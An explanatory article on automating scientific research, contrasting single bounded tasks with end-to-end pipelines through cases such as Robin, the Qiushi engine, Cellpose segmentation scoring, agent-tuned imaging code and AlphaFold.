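# Automating single scientific tasks and automating the whole research process

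## The stages of research, and what it means to automate one or all of them

Research automation, the use of machines to do work that scientists would otherwise do themselves, is older than the present wave of AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, DENDRAL, a program from Stanford, inferred the structures of molecules from mass-spectrometry data at an expert level. In the 2000s, a robot named Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, picked experiments that would tell them apart, and ran those experiments on its own laboratory equipment. King (2026), one of Adam's makers, recounts this history in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He concludes that machines can now do the individual components of science and that the open problem is joining them up.

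AI systems match or beat specialists at many individual research tasks, such as outlining cells in microscope images or predicting the shapes of proteins. Taking research from a question to a confirmed finding, and then to a product that people use, is a different achievement and usually a much harder one. Public claims often conflate the two, partly because "automated", "autonomous" and "end-to-end" have no agreed meaning.

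### From a question to a product

The research pipeline is the chain of stages from choosing a question to confirming a finding and, in applied work, to putting a product into use. A study of dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible blindness, shows what each stage involves. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse announced that Robin, a system it had built out of language models, had identified a candidate drug for the disease. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in enough detail to show who did what.

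| Stage | What it meant in this study | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Finding a treatment for dry macular degeneration | People |
| Forming a hypothesis | Patients might benefit if cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, engulfed more waste | Robin |
| Designing an experiment | Selecting molecules that might have this effect, to try on cells in culture | Robin |
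| Running it | Treating cells with ten of the molecules | People |
| Measuring | Recording how much the cells engulfed | People |
| Analysing | Working out from the data that a molecule called Y-27632 increased the engulfing | Robin |
| Interpreting | Looking for a reason, through a follow-up experiment on gene activity | Robin, with people running the follow-up |
| Confirming | Testing the effect in primary human cells | People at the bench, Robin on the data |
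| Developing a product | Preclinical tests, clinical trials, approval | Still to come |

The drug that FutureHouse announced came from a second round of suggestions and tests. Robin used the results on the first ten molecules to suggest more, and people tested those in the same way. The best of them was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma. Much research repeats stages like this. In *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe scientists moving between ideas, methods, experiments and claims, and returning to earlier stages when new evidence changes what they should test. The stages are kinds of work, and a project may return to any of them several times.

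The stages of research deserve separate names because each can fail on its own. An experiment can disappoint because the apparatus didn't follow the plan or because the plan was poor. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single overall measure of success drops in both cases, without showing whether the plan or its execution needs fixing. A result can also look good when the record behind it doesn't support the claim, so confirming is a separate stage, and much depends on the available check, meaning any procedure that tells whether a result is right. Checks differ greatly in how long they take, from seconds for some proof checkers to years for a clinical trial.

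### Bounded tasks

A bounded task is one stage of research, or part of one, for which people fix the input, the output and the measure of success before the work starts. The analysis stage of the eye study would make a good bounded task. The input would be the engulfing measurements from untreated cultures and from cultures treated with each of the ten molecules. The output would be a verdict on whether each molecule raises engulfing, lowers it, or makes no detectable difference.

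The measure of success is a score, a number computed from the output to measure its quality. Here the score could be the share of molecules on which the system agrees with experienced analysts who worked from the same data. The analysts' verdicts then serve as the ground truth, the answers accepted as correct. With all three parts in place, a team can run the task on a thousand data sets, rank competing systems, and use the score to improve them.

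Interpretation is hard to turn into a bounded task. Robin's follow-up experiment found that Y-27632 raised the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Listing the genes whose activity changed is a bounded task, but deciding whether the change in ABCA1 explains the extra engulfing is harder to define because there is no known answer to check against, and a sensible response might be to propose another experiment.

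Problem formulation has to happen before anyone can specify a task's input, output and score. It means deciding what to ask, what data count and what would be an answer. In the eye study, it included deciding to measure engulfing in a dish as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters, in this case a patient's sight. A perfect score on the analysis would not show whether the proxy was a good one. People chose the disease, but Robin itself chose the proxy after reviewing the literature, so part of the formulation was already automated.

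### Prediction models and agents

A prediction model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers collect examples with known answers. The model produces an output for each example, a program computes how far that output is from the known answer, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the parameters and test the model on examples not used in training. The trained model turns one kind of input into one kind of output. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold, which takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape.

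Models of this sort suit bounded tasks almost by design because, as King observes, people define the problem, select the training data, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, and supply the measure of success. The scientist still does all the work between one model and the next. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) list this work in *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*: finding the relevant literature, choosing tools, preparing their inputs, inspecting failures, reconciling contradictory outputs, and deciding how each result should affect the next step. They argue that as the number of tools grows, this coordination becomes a bottleneck, the stage that limits the pace or yield of the whole pipeline.

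Agents take over some of this in-between work. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it work in steps and use tools, such as a code runner. The language model is itself a prediction model, trained to continue text. The software gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, and the software performs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing the next action. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit on time or money stops it.

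Robin links three agents: Crow reviews literature, Falcon evaluates candidate molecules and Finch analyses data. Another system, the Qiushi Discovery Engine, which Yang and colleagues built for optics, ran for about 21 hours in its longest study. It went through 206 steps, called a language model 3,242 times and used tools 1,242 times.

An agent can call a prediction model as one of its tools, so the two often appear together. A prediction model is easier to evaluate because its output can be compared directly with the ground truth, whereas an agent makes a series of choices, many of which have no accepted right answer. King lists invented references, invalid reasoning and plausible hypotheses without experimental support among the known faults of such systems. He adds that an agent must be more reliable once it controls instruments, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce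 material.

### Three things that go by the name "end-to-end"

End-to-end automation means that a system, rather than people, carries out every stage between a stated start and finish. The phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies those two points, and researchers use it for at least three different sets of research stages.

One way to automate research is to cover the stages from idea to manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine learning research ideas, writes and runs the code to test them, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. All of the system's experiments run on a computer, and the end point is a paper that reviewers would accept.

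A second stretch runs from a hypothesis to a laboratory-confirmed finding. *Embodied Science* (2026) defines an end-to-end discovery cycle as hypothesis, experiment design, physical execution, interpretation and revision. Robin does not meet this definition, despite the title of its announcement, because people ran the physical experiments. The Qiushi Engine comes much closer. Its open-ended study began with only the theme of optical computing for AI. Working on real optical equipment, the engine proposed a previously unreported mechanism, in which scattered light and a detector together combine input signals in pairs, and confirmed it by measurement.

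Researchers still disagree about how often the whole research process has been automated. In their July 2026 roadmap, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote that they knew of no verified case of an agent making a new discovery and validating it by experiment from end to end. By their account, the best-funded efforts fell short in different ways: some left the bench work to people, some had their claims of novelty contested, and some closed the whole loop only in computation.

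The Qiushi study, from April, is hard to reconcile with such a categorical statement. In September, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reported on a closed loop at Chalmers University of Technology, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without a person in between. Eve, a robot scientist newly equipped with language models and automated reasoning, identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with minimal human intervention. Automation from hypothesis to finding therefore exists, though in settings where people had already put the instruments under computer control.

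The longest stretch runs from a biological target, the molecule in the body that a drug is meant to act on, to an approved product. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. Phase III is the last round of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico credits one of its programs with prioritising the target, a protein called TNIK, and another with generating the molecule. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. AIAIAI.FYI also warns that the label "AI-discovered" may mean that AI was used at a single step or at all of them.

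Success in one of these stretches is not evidence of success in the others. A workshop paper on neural networks requires no work with living cells or patients, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the system that wrote it could keep a cell culture healthy or notice that an instrument had drifted. Similarly, a finding in cultured cells doesn't show that a treatment works in patients. Nature Asia's summary of the journal publication on Robin notes that its treatments would still require preclinical tests and clinical trials. According to FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25% to 30% from Phase 3. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. Conversely, approval of rentosertib would show that the molecule works, but not that software can carry out research unaided.

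### How much a system covers and how much it decides

Two systems that span the same stages of research can still differ in how much they decide for themselves. Xu and colleagues give two laboratory examples: a liquid-handling robot that follows a script while a person selects the experiments, and an optimisation program that selects the experiments while a person carries out every operation by hand.

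The survey *AutoResearch AI* (May 2026) divides research into five stages: grounding in the literature, forming hypotheses and plans, experimenting, validating and reviewing, and reporting. It separately grades autonomy from L0 to L4. At L0, people do everything. At L1, AI helps with individual tasks such as searching or drafting. At L2, AI does substantial work, perhaps across many stages, while people verify the results and decide what to accept. At L3, AI leads the research, dropping weak lines of work and continuing good ones, and people step in when something goes wrong. At L4, routine research would no longer need people to reach a conclusion.

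The survey's central warning is that "pipeline breadth can be mistaken for scientific autonomy", so it assigns each system the lowest level that fits what the system has demonstrated. It therefore places both The AI Scientist, which covers everything from idea to paper, and Coscientist, a chemistry system that executes single well-specified steps, at L2. In both cases, people still judge whether the results are valid. Yamada and colleagues also relied on human judgment with their own system, selecting its most promising outputs at each stage before sending three papers to the workshop, although nobody altered the papers themselves.

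The Qiushi Engine is an awkward fit for L2 because it can reject its own weak claims, which is much of what *AutoResearch AI* requires of an L3 system. In an earlier study, it had focused light through a scattering material. Its critic agent judged that the same data did not support a stronger claim about reconstructing images. The system then ran a follow-up experiment, got a negative result and narrowed its conclusion.

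The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, also uses levels L0 to L4, but it reserves the top level for systems whose results feed back into their next step, so it rates The AI Scientist L4. The two surveys may still agree about what the system does, because the May scale is based on who has the authority to accept a result and the August scale on how the steps connect. King uses six levels and insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability and from the importance of the results, since a system that needs no supervision may still produce trivial or incorrect work. In the most recent survey, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also set stages against levels of autonomy, and they expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging answers. An account of what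 the AI did, what people did and what was measured is more informative than a level number.

### The order of the cases

The seven cases that follow are arranged roughly from a single task to a finished product. Finding cells in microscope images is one part of measuring. Predicting the shapes of proteins is also a bounded task, and the predictions can be checked against structures determined in the laboratory. The fruit-fly experiment covers both measuring and analysis, from raw video to a statistical test, and laboratories where AI chooses the experiments add design and physical execution. Machine-learning papers and mathematical proofs come next because both can go from an idea to a finished result without a laboratory, though a proof can be checked far more decisively than a paper. The path of a drug from target to patients comes last because it is the longest and has the slowest checks.

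In this order, most of the cases involve automating work that people still did in the earlier ones, which makes it easier to see where the difficulty arises. The cases also provide evidence on how much speeding up one stage speeds up the whole process, and on how to tell which tasks AI can take over, including whether science divides into "easy" and "hard" problems.

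## Finding cells in microscope images

Segmentation means deciding which pixels in an image belong to which object. Segmenting a microscope image of cells produces one mask per cell, and every pixel belongs either to one mask or to the background. With the masks, a biologist can count the cells, measure their size and shape, and add up the light from a fluorescent dye inside each one to estimate how much of a protein it contains. Without them, the biologist can measure only the total light in the image, and a low total could mean that every cell makes a little of the protein or that a few cells make a lot.

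Many laboratories still trace cells by hand. With drawing software made for the purpose, a person can outline 300 to 600 cells an hour. A single experiment may generate thousands of images, as Hui, Qu and colleagues note in *Microscopy Matching* (2026). A thousand images with a hundred cells in each would take one person about 170 to 330 hours.

Segmentation is a bounded task, scored by comparing its masks with ones that a person drew. Someone has to choose the cells, the stain and the microscope beforehand, and use the masks to answer a biological question afterward.

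### How Cellpose separates cells that touch

The hard part of finding cells is separating the ones that touch. Labelling each pixel "cell" or "background" is enough when cells are scattered, but in tissue, where cells press against one another, it merges them into one large blob. An older family of methods treats brightness as a landscape and assigns each pixel to the basin it lies in. This works when brightness changes smoothly from the middle of a cell to its edge. But many dyes stay out of the nucleus, so one cell can form several basins and be split into pieces.

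Cellpose, which Carsen Stringer and Marius Pachitariu developed at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States, avoids this problem by replacing brightness with a simulated temperature map. To prepare the training data, a person first traces the cells in an image. A program then simulates heat spreading from the centre of each cell without crossing its outline, so the cell is hottest in the middle and cooler towards the edge. At every pixel, the program records the direction in which the temperature rises fastest, which gives an arrow leading towards the centre. In a bent cell, the arrows follow the bend instead of cutting across the gap.

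A neural network then learns to predict the arrows from the image alone. For each pixel, it outputs the arrow's horizontal and vertical parts and a score for how likely the pixel is to lie inside a cell.

In the last step, which involves no learning, the program moves each pixel that probably lies inside a cell a short way along its arrow, reads the arrow at the new position, and moves it again. After many moves the pixels have gathered at a few points, and those that reached the same point form one cell. Janelia's *New tool maps boundaries of diverse cells in microscope images* compares this to water running downhill, with each cell's centre as a valley and its boundary as high ground. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a shared wall have arrows that point in opposite directions, so they end up in different cells.

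The method needs a lot of human work at the start. The original training set held more than 70,000 outlined objects in 608 images, and Michalis Michaelos, a research technician, traced boundaries in the images. The developers also included pictures of fruit, rocks and jellyfish because they thought a network trained on many kinds of repeated object would handle unfamiliar cells better.

### Overlap and average precision

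To score a segmentation, one first needs a rule for when a predicted mask counts as the same cell as a hand-drawn one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120 pixels between them, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 80/120, or 0.67. Identical masks score 1 and masks that don't overlap score 0. Most studies call a pair a match if its IoU is at least 0.5.

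A program then pairs the masks off one to one and counts three things. True positives (TP) are the matched cells, false positives (FP) are predicted masks without a partner, and false negatives (FN) are hand-drawn cells that the prediction missed. Cellpose's average precision puts them together:

AP = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a person traced 100 cells and the program drew 95 masks, 90 of which match. That leaves 5 false masks and 10 missed cells, so the score is 90 / (90 + 5 + 10) = 0.857. The program found 90% of the cells, but the false masks lower the score below 0.9.

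The score also depends heavily on the threshold. If 20 of those 90 matches have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75, raising the threshold to 0.75 makes each of them count as both a false mask and a missed cell. The counts become 70, 25 and 30, and the score falls to 0.56 although no mask has changed. This matters when exact outlines are needed. *Omnipose*, a study of bacterial segmentation, found Cellpose better than the other programs it compared, yet only 81% of Cellpose's predictions had an IoU above 0.8. That shortfall limits work on where a protein sits within a cell. Following arrows to a centre also works only as far as the centre can be correctly defined, according to the same study.

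Scores with the same name may not be comparable either. *Microscopy Cell Segmentation*, a review with its own benchmark, defines "average precision" as the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. A model could get quite different scores under the two definitions.

In its first test on varied images, published in 2021, Cellpose had an average precision of 0.77 at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 0.61 for each of two leading alternatives.

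### Cellpose-SAM and the limit set by human disagreement

The ground truth in all these tests is what a person drew, and people disagree about where a faint edge lies and whether a smudge is a cell. The standard way to measure this disagreement is to have two people outline the same images independently, then score one person's masks against the other's, treating those as correct. This score is called the inter-human agreement.

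A model that reaches this level agrees with an annotator as well as a second annotator would, but a model can score higher. Suppose a large panel of experts would agree that an image contains 100 cells. Anna misses five of them and Ben misses five others. Scored against Ben, Anna has 90 matches, 5 masks that Ben lacks and 5 misses, which gives 0.90. A model that gave the panel's answer would have 95 matches, 5 masks that Ben lacks and no misses, which gives 0.95. The error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 because the second comparison contains only Ben's mistakes.

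That higher figure is the human-consensus bound, an estimate of how well a hypothetical consensus of many annotators would score against one annotator's work. Even a perfect model would get an imperfect score on such a test. Cellpose-SAM is the version of Cellpose released in April 2025. Its developers estimated that a consensus segmentation could halve error rates, as in the example. They reported that Cellpose-SAM scores substantially better than inter-human agreement and approaches the consensus bound.

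"Better than human" here means only that the model agrees with an annotator more closely than another annotator does, presumably because training on many people's outlines averages out their individual mistakes. Training doesn't average out mistakes that everyone makes. If no annotator can see a very faint cell, the consensus will omit it, and a model that found it would lose points.

The improvement came from combining Cellpose with SAM, the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model that outlines an object when a user points to it. *Bridging Foundation Models and ASTM Metallurgical Standards for Automated Grain Size Estimation* (2026), which deals with the grains in metals, describes the combined model, Cellpose-SAM. It keeps the part of SAM that converts an image into a detailed numerical description, but replaces the part that draws outlines on request with a layer that predicts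 the same three numbers per pixel as before. The arrow-following step is unchanged. The developers also trained the model to tolerate noise, blur, and changes in cell size or in the order of the colour channels.

Tests by other groups broadly support the claim that it leads the field. In *Microscopy Cell Segmentation*, it came first on all five image collections. In *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, Archit and Pape (2026) call it the state of the art, though they found that μSAM, another adaptation of SAM, was competitive once they added a new step to μSAM.

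It is less clear that software matches people on objects that look unlike ordinary cells. *Approaching human parity in the quality of automated organoid image segmentation* (Cartwright, 2026) compared a new method for organoids, small clumps of tissue grown in the laboratory, with the variation between independent annotators. The method performed at their level by one measure and very close to it by others. Cellpose-SAM had more trouble with microtubules, the thin filaments that help give a cell its shape. In *Synthetic data enables human-grade microtubule analysis with foundation models for segmentation*, it found nothing in 27% of the images with its default settings. Yet it still did well on the measurements that biologists would take from the results, so a segmentation score may not reflect how useful the output is.

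Cellpose's *Models* page lists three models from June 2026. One is a second version of Cellpose-SAM with a correction to its training for low-contrast regions. The other two, one large and one smaller, replace SAM with DINOv3, another general-purpose image model. The comparisons described below date from spring 2026, so they don't include these models.

### Agents that adapt imaging tools to new data

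Laboratories still have to adapt a good general model to their own images, because microscopes, stains and lighting differ. They can retrain the model, which requires labelled images, or write code that adjusts the images before they enter the model and cleans up the masks that come out. In *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had agents write this code.

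The researchers used three existing tools without changing them. In each round, an agent wrote three pairs of functions. One function in each pair prepared the images, and the other cleaned up the tool's output. Software then ran the tool with each pair on the validation set, a small set of images that people had already labelled, and returned the scores. Each run had 20 rounds and each tool got 20 runs, which made 1,200 pairs per tool. The researchers compared the agent's functions with those written by the tools' developers.

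| Tool | What it finds | Score used | Expert code | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Glowing spots that mark single molecules | F1, which balances false spots against missed ones | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| Cellpose | Cells | Average precision at IoU 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| MedSAM | Structures in medical images, here photographs of skin | Sum of two measures of agreement, maximum 2 | 0.820 | 0.971 |

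The gain for MedSAM is large, about 18%. Its developers' clean-up step was fairly standard, which left room for improvement. The gain for Cellpose is 0.007, less than 2%. The test used an older version of Cellpose, cyto3, so the result is weak evidence of how much an agent could improve Cellpose-SAM.

To get the agent's figures, Wang and colleagues ranked the functions by validation score, tried the top 15 from all the runs on a separate set of test images, and reported the highest test score. They did this to guard against overfitting, which is when code suits the quirks of the validation images and does worse on others. But a laboratory with a new data set could not copy the procedure, because it would have no test answers to use in picking the best function. The highest of 15 somewhat noisy scores also tends to exceed a typical one, which could account for part of the 0.007 gain.

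In a supplement, Wang and colleagues divided the Cellpose images at random in four different ways. The agent beat the expert code in all four splits, averaging 0.411 to the code's 0.408. This is only partly reassuring, because picking the winner by test score would favour the agent in every split. Stronger evidence comes from the ten best candidates from every run, 200 for each tool. On the test images, 80.5% of them beat the expert code for Cellpose and 95.5% did for MedSAM, so the small Cellpose gain looks real. Only 10.5% did for Polaris, so its reported gain depends much more on picking the right candidate. The team attributes this to one threshold setting in Polaris for which the language model kept suggesting poor values.

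Wang and colleagues also found that, of 1,200 Cellpose functions, 2.6% beat the expert code on both sets of images and 0.7% beat it on the validation images only. They take the second figure as a sign that overfitting is rare. But a laboratory would adopt a function only after seeing it win on its own labelled images, and by these figures about one in five of those winners would then fail to beat the expert code on new images.

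More searching made the overfitting worse. The team added a program that fine-tuned the numerical settings in the agent's code for Polaris. Halving the amount of fine-tuning lowered the validation score from 0.733 to 0.718 but raised the test score from 0.877 to 0.910. With fewer than a hundred labelled images to learn from, the extra fine-tuning fitted the settings to those particular images.

The claim that the agent can "outperform experts" also needs qualifying, because the expert code it beat was a general-purpose default. Cellpose's developers refined their preparation code over three years, alongside the model, to serve every kind of image that users might bring. The agent tuned its code to one collection and was tested on more images from the same collection. The study doesn't show how the agent would compare with an expert who spent a few days on that collection alone. The same limitation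 applies to a further test on X-ray images, where the agent scored 0.880 and the expert code 0.750, because the MedSAM developers had written their code for several types of scan.

For a working laboratory, the comparison with a default may still be the relevant one, because without the agents it would often use the tool as it comes or spend weeks adapting it. The agents needed one or two days of computing, and people had only to supply the labelled images and the score. Functions the agents wrote in the project have since been added to the official code of a production tool.

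### Images from unfamiliar laboratories

Segmentation models tend to score better on benchmarks than they would on new kinds of images, because the test images often come from the same collections as the training images. Hui and colleagues gathered a harder set of images from about 200 sets of experiments in around 135 laboratories, each taken under different conditions. They report that existing methods failed drastically on it.

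Hui and colleagues say these models fail because, in learning what cells look like under certain stains and microscopes, they also learn something about the stains and microscopes. Their own system, MicroscopyMatching, compares regions within a single image. The user can draw a box around one example of the object, and the system looks for regions that resemble it; without a box, it looks for patterns that repeat. Since the example and its matches come from the same image, they share the same lighting and stain. To make the comparison, the system uses an image generator, a type of model that has to learn which parts of a picture go together in order to draw convincing ones. Hui and colleagues report results comparable to those of human experts.

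MicroscopyMatching beat Cellpose3 and other methods in segmentation. All the competitors had been trained on the same four public collections, which makes the comparison of methods fair. But the comparison doesn't show how Cellpose-SAM, with its broader training, would have done on the 200 experiments.

In *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data*, Miao, Surguladze and colleagues (2026) at Duke University tested Cellpose-SAM on new images. They took their own pictures of cultured cells, so no model could have seen them in training, and had experts outline the cells. In fluorescence images, Cellpose-SAM and two other SAM-based models did about as well as the experts. In phase-contrast images, which show unstained cells and have softer edges, Cellpose-SAM was the best of four models but still missed several cells. Retraining it on six outlined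 images recovered some of the missed cells, but the improvement was not statistically significant, with only three images left for testing.

CellSAM, another of the models, came last on the phase-contrast images. It often outlined only part of a cell, and it scored below the older Cellpose cyto3. In its developers' own tests, reported in *CellSAM*, it had outperformed general-purpose Cellpose models, including cyto3, in almost every comparison. Both results could be correct, because rankings depend on the images. A laboratory therefore can't tell from a published benchmark which model will suit its own images.

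### When the choice of model changes the biology

Miao and colleagues then examined how differences between the masks affect the biological results. They ran six segmentation models on eight images of human intestine, in which more than 40 stains each marked a different protein. For every mask, they computed the average brightness of each stain. A program grouped cells with similar brightness profiles, and people then identified the cell type in each of the 251 groups.

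No model was best throughout. Cellpose-SAM drew particularly accurate boundaries in the tightly packed lining of the intestine where the staining was strong, but missed cells with dim nuclei around blood vessels. The analysis found 20 cell types that formed clean groups of their own with at least one model's masks, but only 14 did so with every model's masks. Interstitial cells of Cajal, rare cells that help control the gut's movements, formed a separate group only with Mesmer's masks. A type of dividing cell that renews the lining formed one only with Cellpose-SAM's and CellSAM's masks. Natural killer cells, which human experts had identified in the same tissue, did not form their own group with any model's masks.

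This happens because small errors in the masks carry over into the protein measurements. If a mask is slightly too large, it includes light from the neighbouring cell, and its own cell seems to contain proteins that it lacks. In the intestine, mucus-producing cells sit beside the immature cells that renew the lining, and a shift in the boundary between them changed how many of each the analysis reported. A mask can easily pass the 0.5 threshold and still mix up two neighbours in this way. However, Miao and colleagues suggest that Mesmer's larger masks may be the reason it picked up the faint signals of the rare cells.

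Choosing a segmentation model is thus partly a scientific decision that can't be based on average precision alone. Miao and colleagues recommend trying several models on one's own data and comparing the biological results. This comparison requires someone who knows which cell types should be present.

### A parasite analysis with 89% accuracy

An agent can also take over the steps that follow segmentation. Agentic-J is a group of agents that take requests in plain language and operate Fiji, a widely used program for analysing microscope images. Johanns, Moor and colleagues (*Agentic-J*, 2026) tried it on a published study's question of whether a cell is more likely to die when the parasite *Leishmania major* multiplies inside it.

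The researchers supplied a video of living cells with parasites inside them, and an image of the same cells after they had been chemically fixed and stained with TUNEL, which marks the nuclei of dying cells. They also supplied the positions of 45 parasites, which experts had marked by hand. The researchers judged that marking the parasites by hand was still much quicker than building a model to find them.

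Agentic-J wrote and ran the rest of the analysis. It lined up the last frame of the film with the fixed image, measured the red and green light from each parasite, and used those measurements to calculate how fast the parasite was multiplying. It segmented the nuclei, sorted them into dying and not dying by the brightness of the stain, and assigned each parasite to the nearest nucleus if one lay within a set distance. Then it produced the statistics and plots.

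It found a nucleus for 38 of the 45 parasites. Compared with the experts' judgement of which parasites sat in dying cells, its accuracy was 88.89%, its specificity 100% and its sensitivity 50%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Specificity is the share of parasites in surviving cells that the workflow classed correctly, and sensitivity is the same share for parasites in dying cells. If the percentages refer to all 45 parasites, only one set of counts fits them:

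| | Experts: cell dying | Experts: cell not dying |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic-J: dying | 5 | 0 |
| Agentic-J: not dying, or no nucleus found | 5 | 35 |

The workflow was right in 40 of 45 cases, an accuracy of 88.89%. But only ten parasites were in dying cells, and the workflow missed five of them. Accuracy stays high because most of the cells in the sample survived. A program that labeled every cell as surviving would be right in 35 of the 45 cases, an accuracy of 78%, but would find no dying cells.

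The biologist's question is about the dying cells, so sensitivity matters more. An analysis that misses half of them understates the death rate by half, from ten in 45 to five in 45. It also has only five dying cells to use when comparing how fast the parasites multiplied, and if the other five are counted as survivors, they blur the difference between the groups. The losses may not be random. Fixation can distort cells and shift a nucleus away from its parasite, and if that happens more to dying cells, the ones that remain are unrepresentative.

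In this case the conclusion still held, as the relationship between parasite growth and cell death was statistically similar to the one based on the experts' labels. Johanns and colleagues could check this only because the experts had already labeled the data, and a new study would have no such labels to compare with.

Agentic-J did report in its output that many parasites had no nucleus assigned to them, and suggested that the distance limit might be too strict or the stain threshold inaccurate. It also saved images with the results drawn over them, so a user can see which parasites have no assigned nucleus and relax the limit. The user must judge how far to relax it, because too generous a limit would pair parasites with the nuclei of neighbouring cells. Johanns and colleagues concluded that expert refinement remained critical for such cases.

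## Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. But determining a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, and fewer than one known protein in a thousand has an experimental structure.

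Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is a bounded task. The input is the sequence, the output is a position in space for each atom, and the score measures how closely those positions match an experimental structure. The ground truth is more reliable than in cell segmentation because it comes from physical measurements rather than an annotator's judgement, although two experiments on the same protein still give slightly different results.

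In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted protein shapes with near-experimental accuracy. Two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company began publishing the predictions for free in July 2021. Because the whole field got them at once, economists can compare the science done before and after their release.

### The question, the archive and the contest

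DeepMind took on a problem that biologists had already formulated. They had been asking for half a century how a protein's sequence determines its shape, and they had built both the training data and the test.

The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results since the early 1970s and have had to do so to publish since the 1990s. Laboratories have solved about 130,000 distinct protein structures, which would have cost $13 billion at $100,000 each. In *Starting at Go*, the cell biologist Rothman (2023) traces AlphaFold's success to these decades of experiments and to earlier statistical methods, as well as to the new neural networks.

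The test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest that computational biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet made public, then compare the teams' predictions with the experimental structures. This avoids a weakness in the tests of imaging agents, which allowed the best attempt to be chosen by looking at the answers.

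A central CASP score, GDT_TS, depends on how many amino acids the prediction puts close to the right place. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can. It then finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

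If 70% of the amino acids lie within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 87.5. CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

### From related sequences to a structure

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape using slight differences between the versions of that protein found in species with a common ancestor. Suppose two amino acids sit far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one bulkier may spoil the fit, and the protein is more likely to keep working if the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many species.

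Search programs collect the related sequences and line them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position on the chain. One of the databases they search covers 2.2 billion protein sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that works on this table alongside a second one, which has an entry for the relative position of every pair of amino acids. A stack of 48 processing blocks passes information back and forth between the tables. The entries for different pairs also have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network adjusts the entry for each pair using the other two sides of such triangles.

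The last part of the network converts the tables into a structure. All the amino acids start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them in steps until they form a shape. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. They used it to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on those predictions and the Protein Data Bank structures. The two stages of training took about 11 days.

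In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, and the next-best team's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in it. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the contest result was not due to the organisers' choice of proteins.

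AlphaFold 2 also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for each amino acid. During training, the network learned to estimate how well the distances around each amino acid would match the experimental ones. Biologists commonly treat scores above 70 as usable and scores above 90 as very reliable, so they can trust one region of a structure and ignore another. The score is a good guide but can mislead. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence were misplaced by a meaningful distance.

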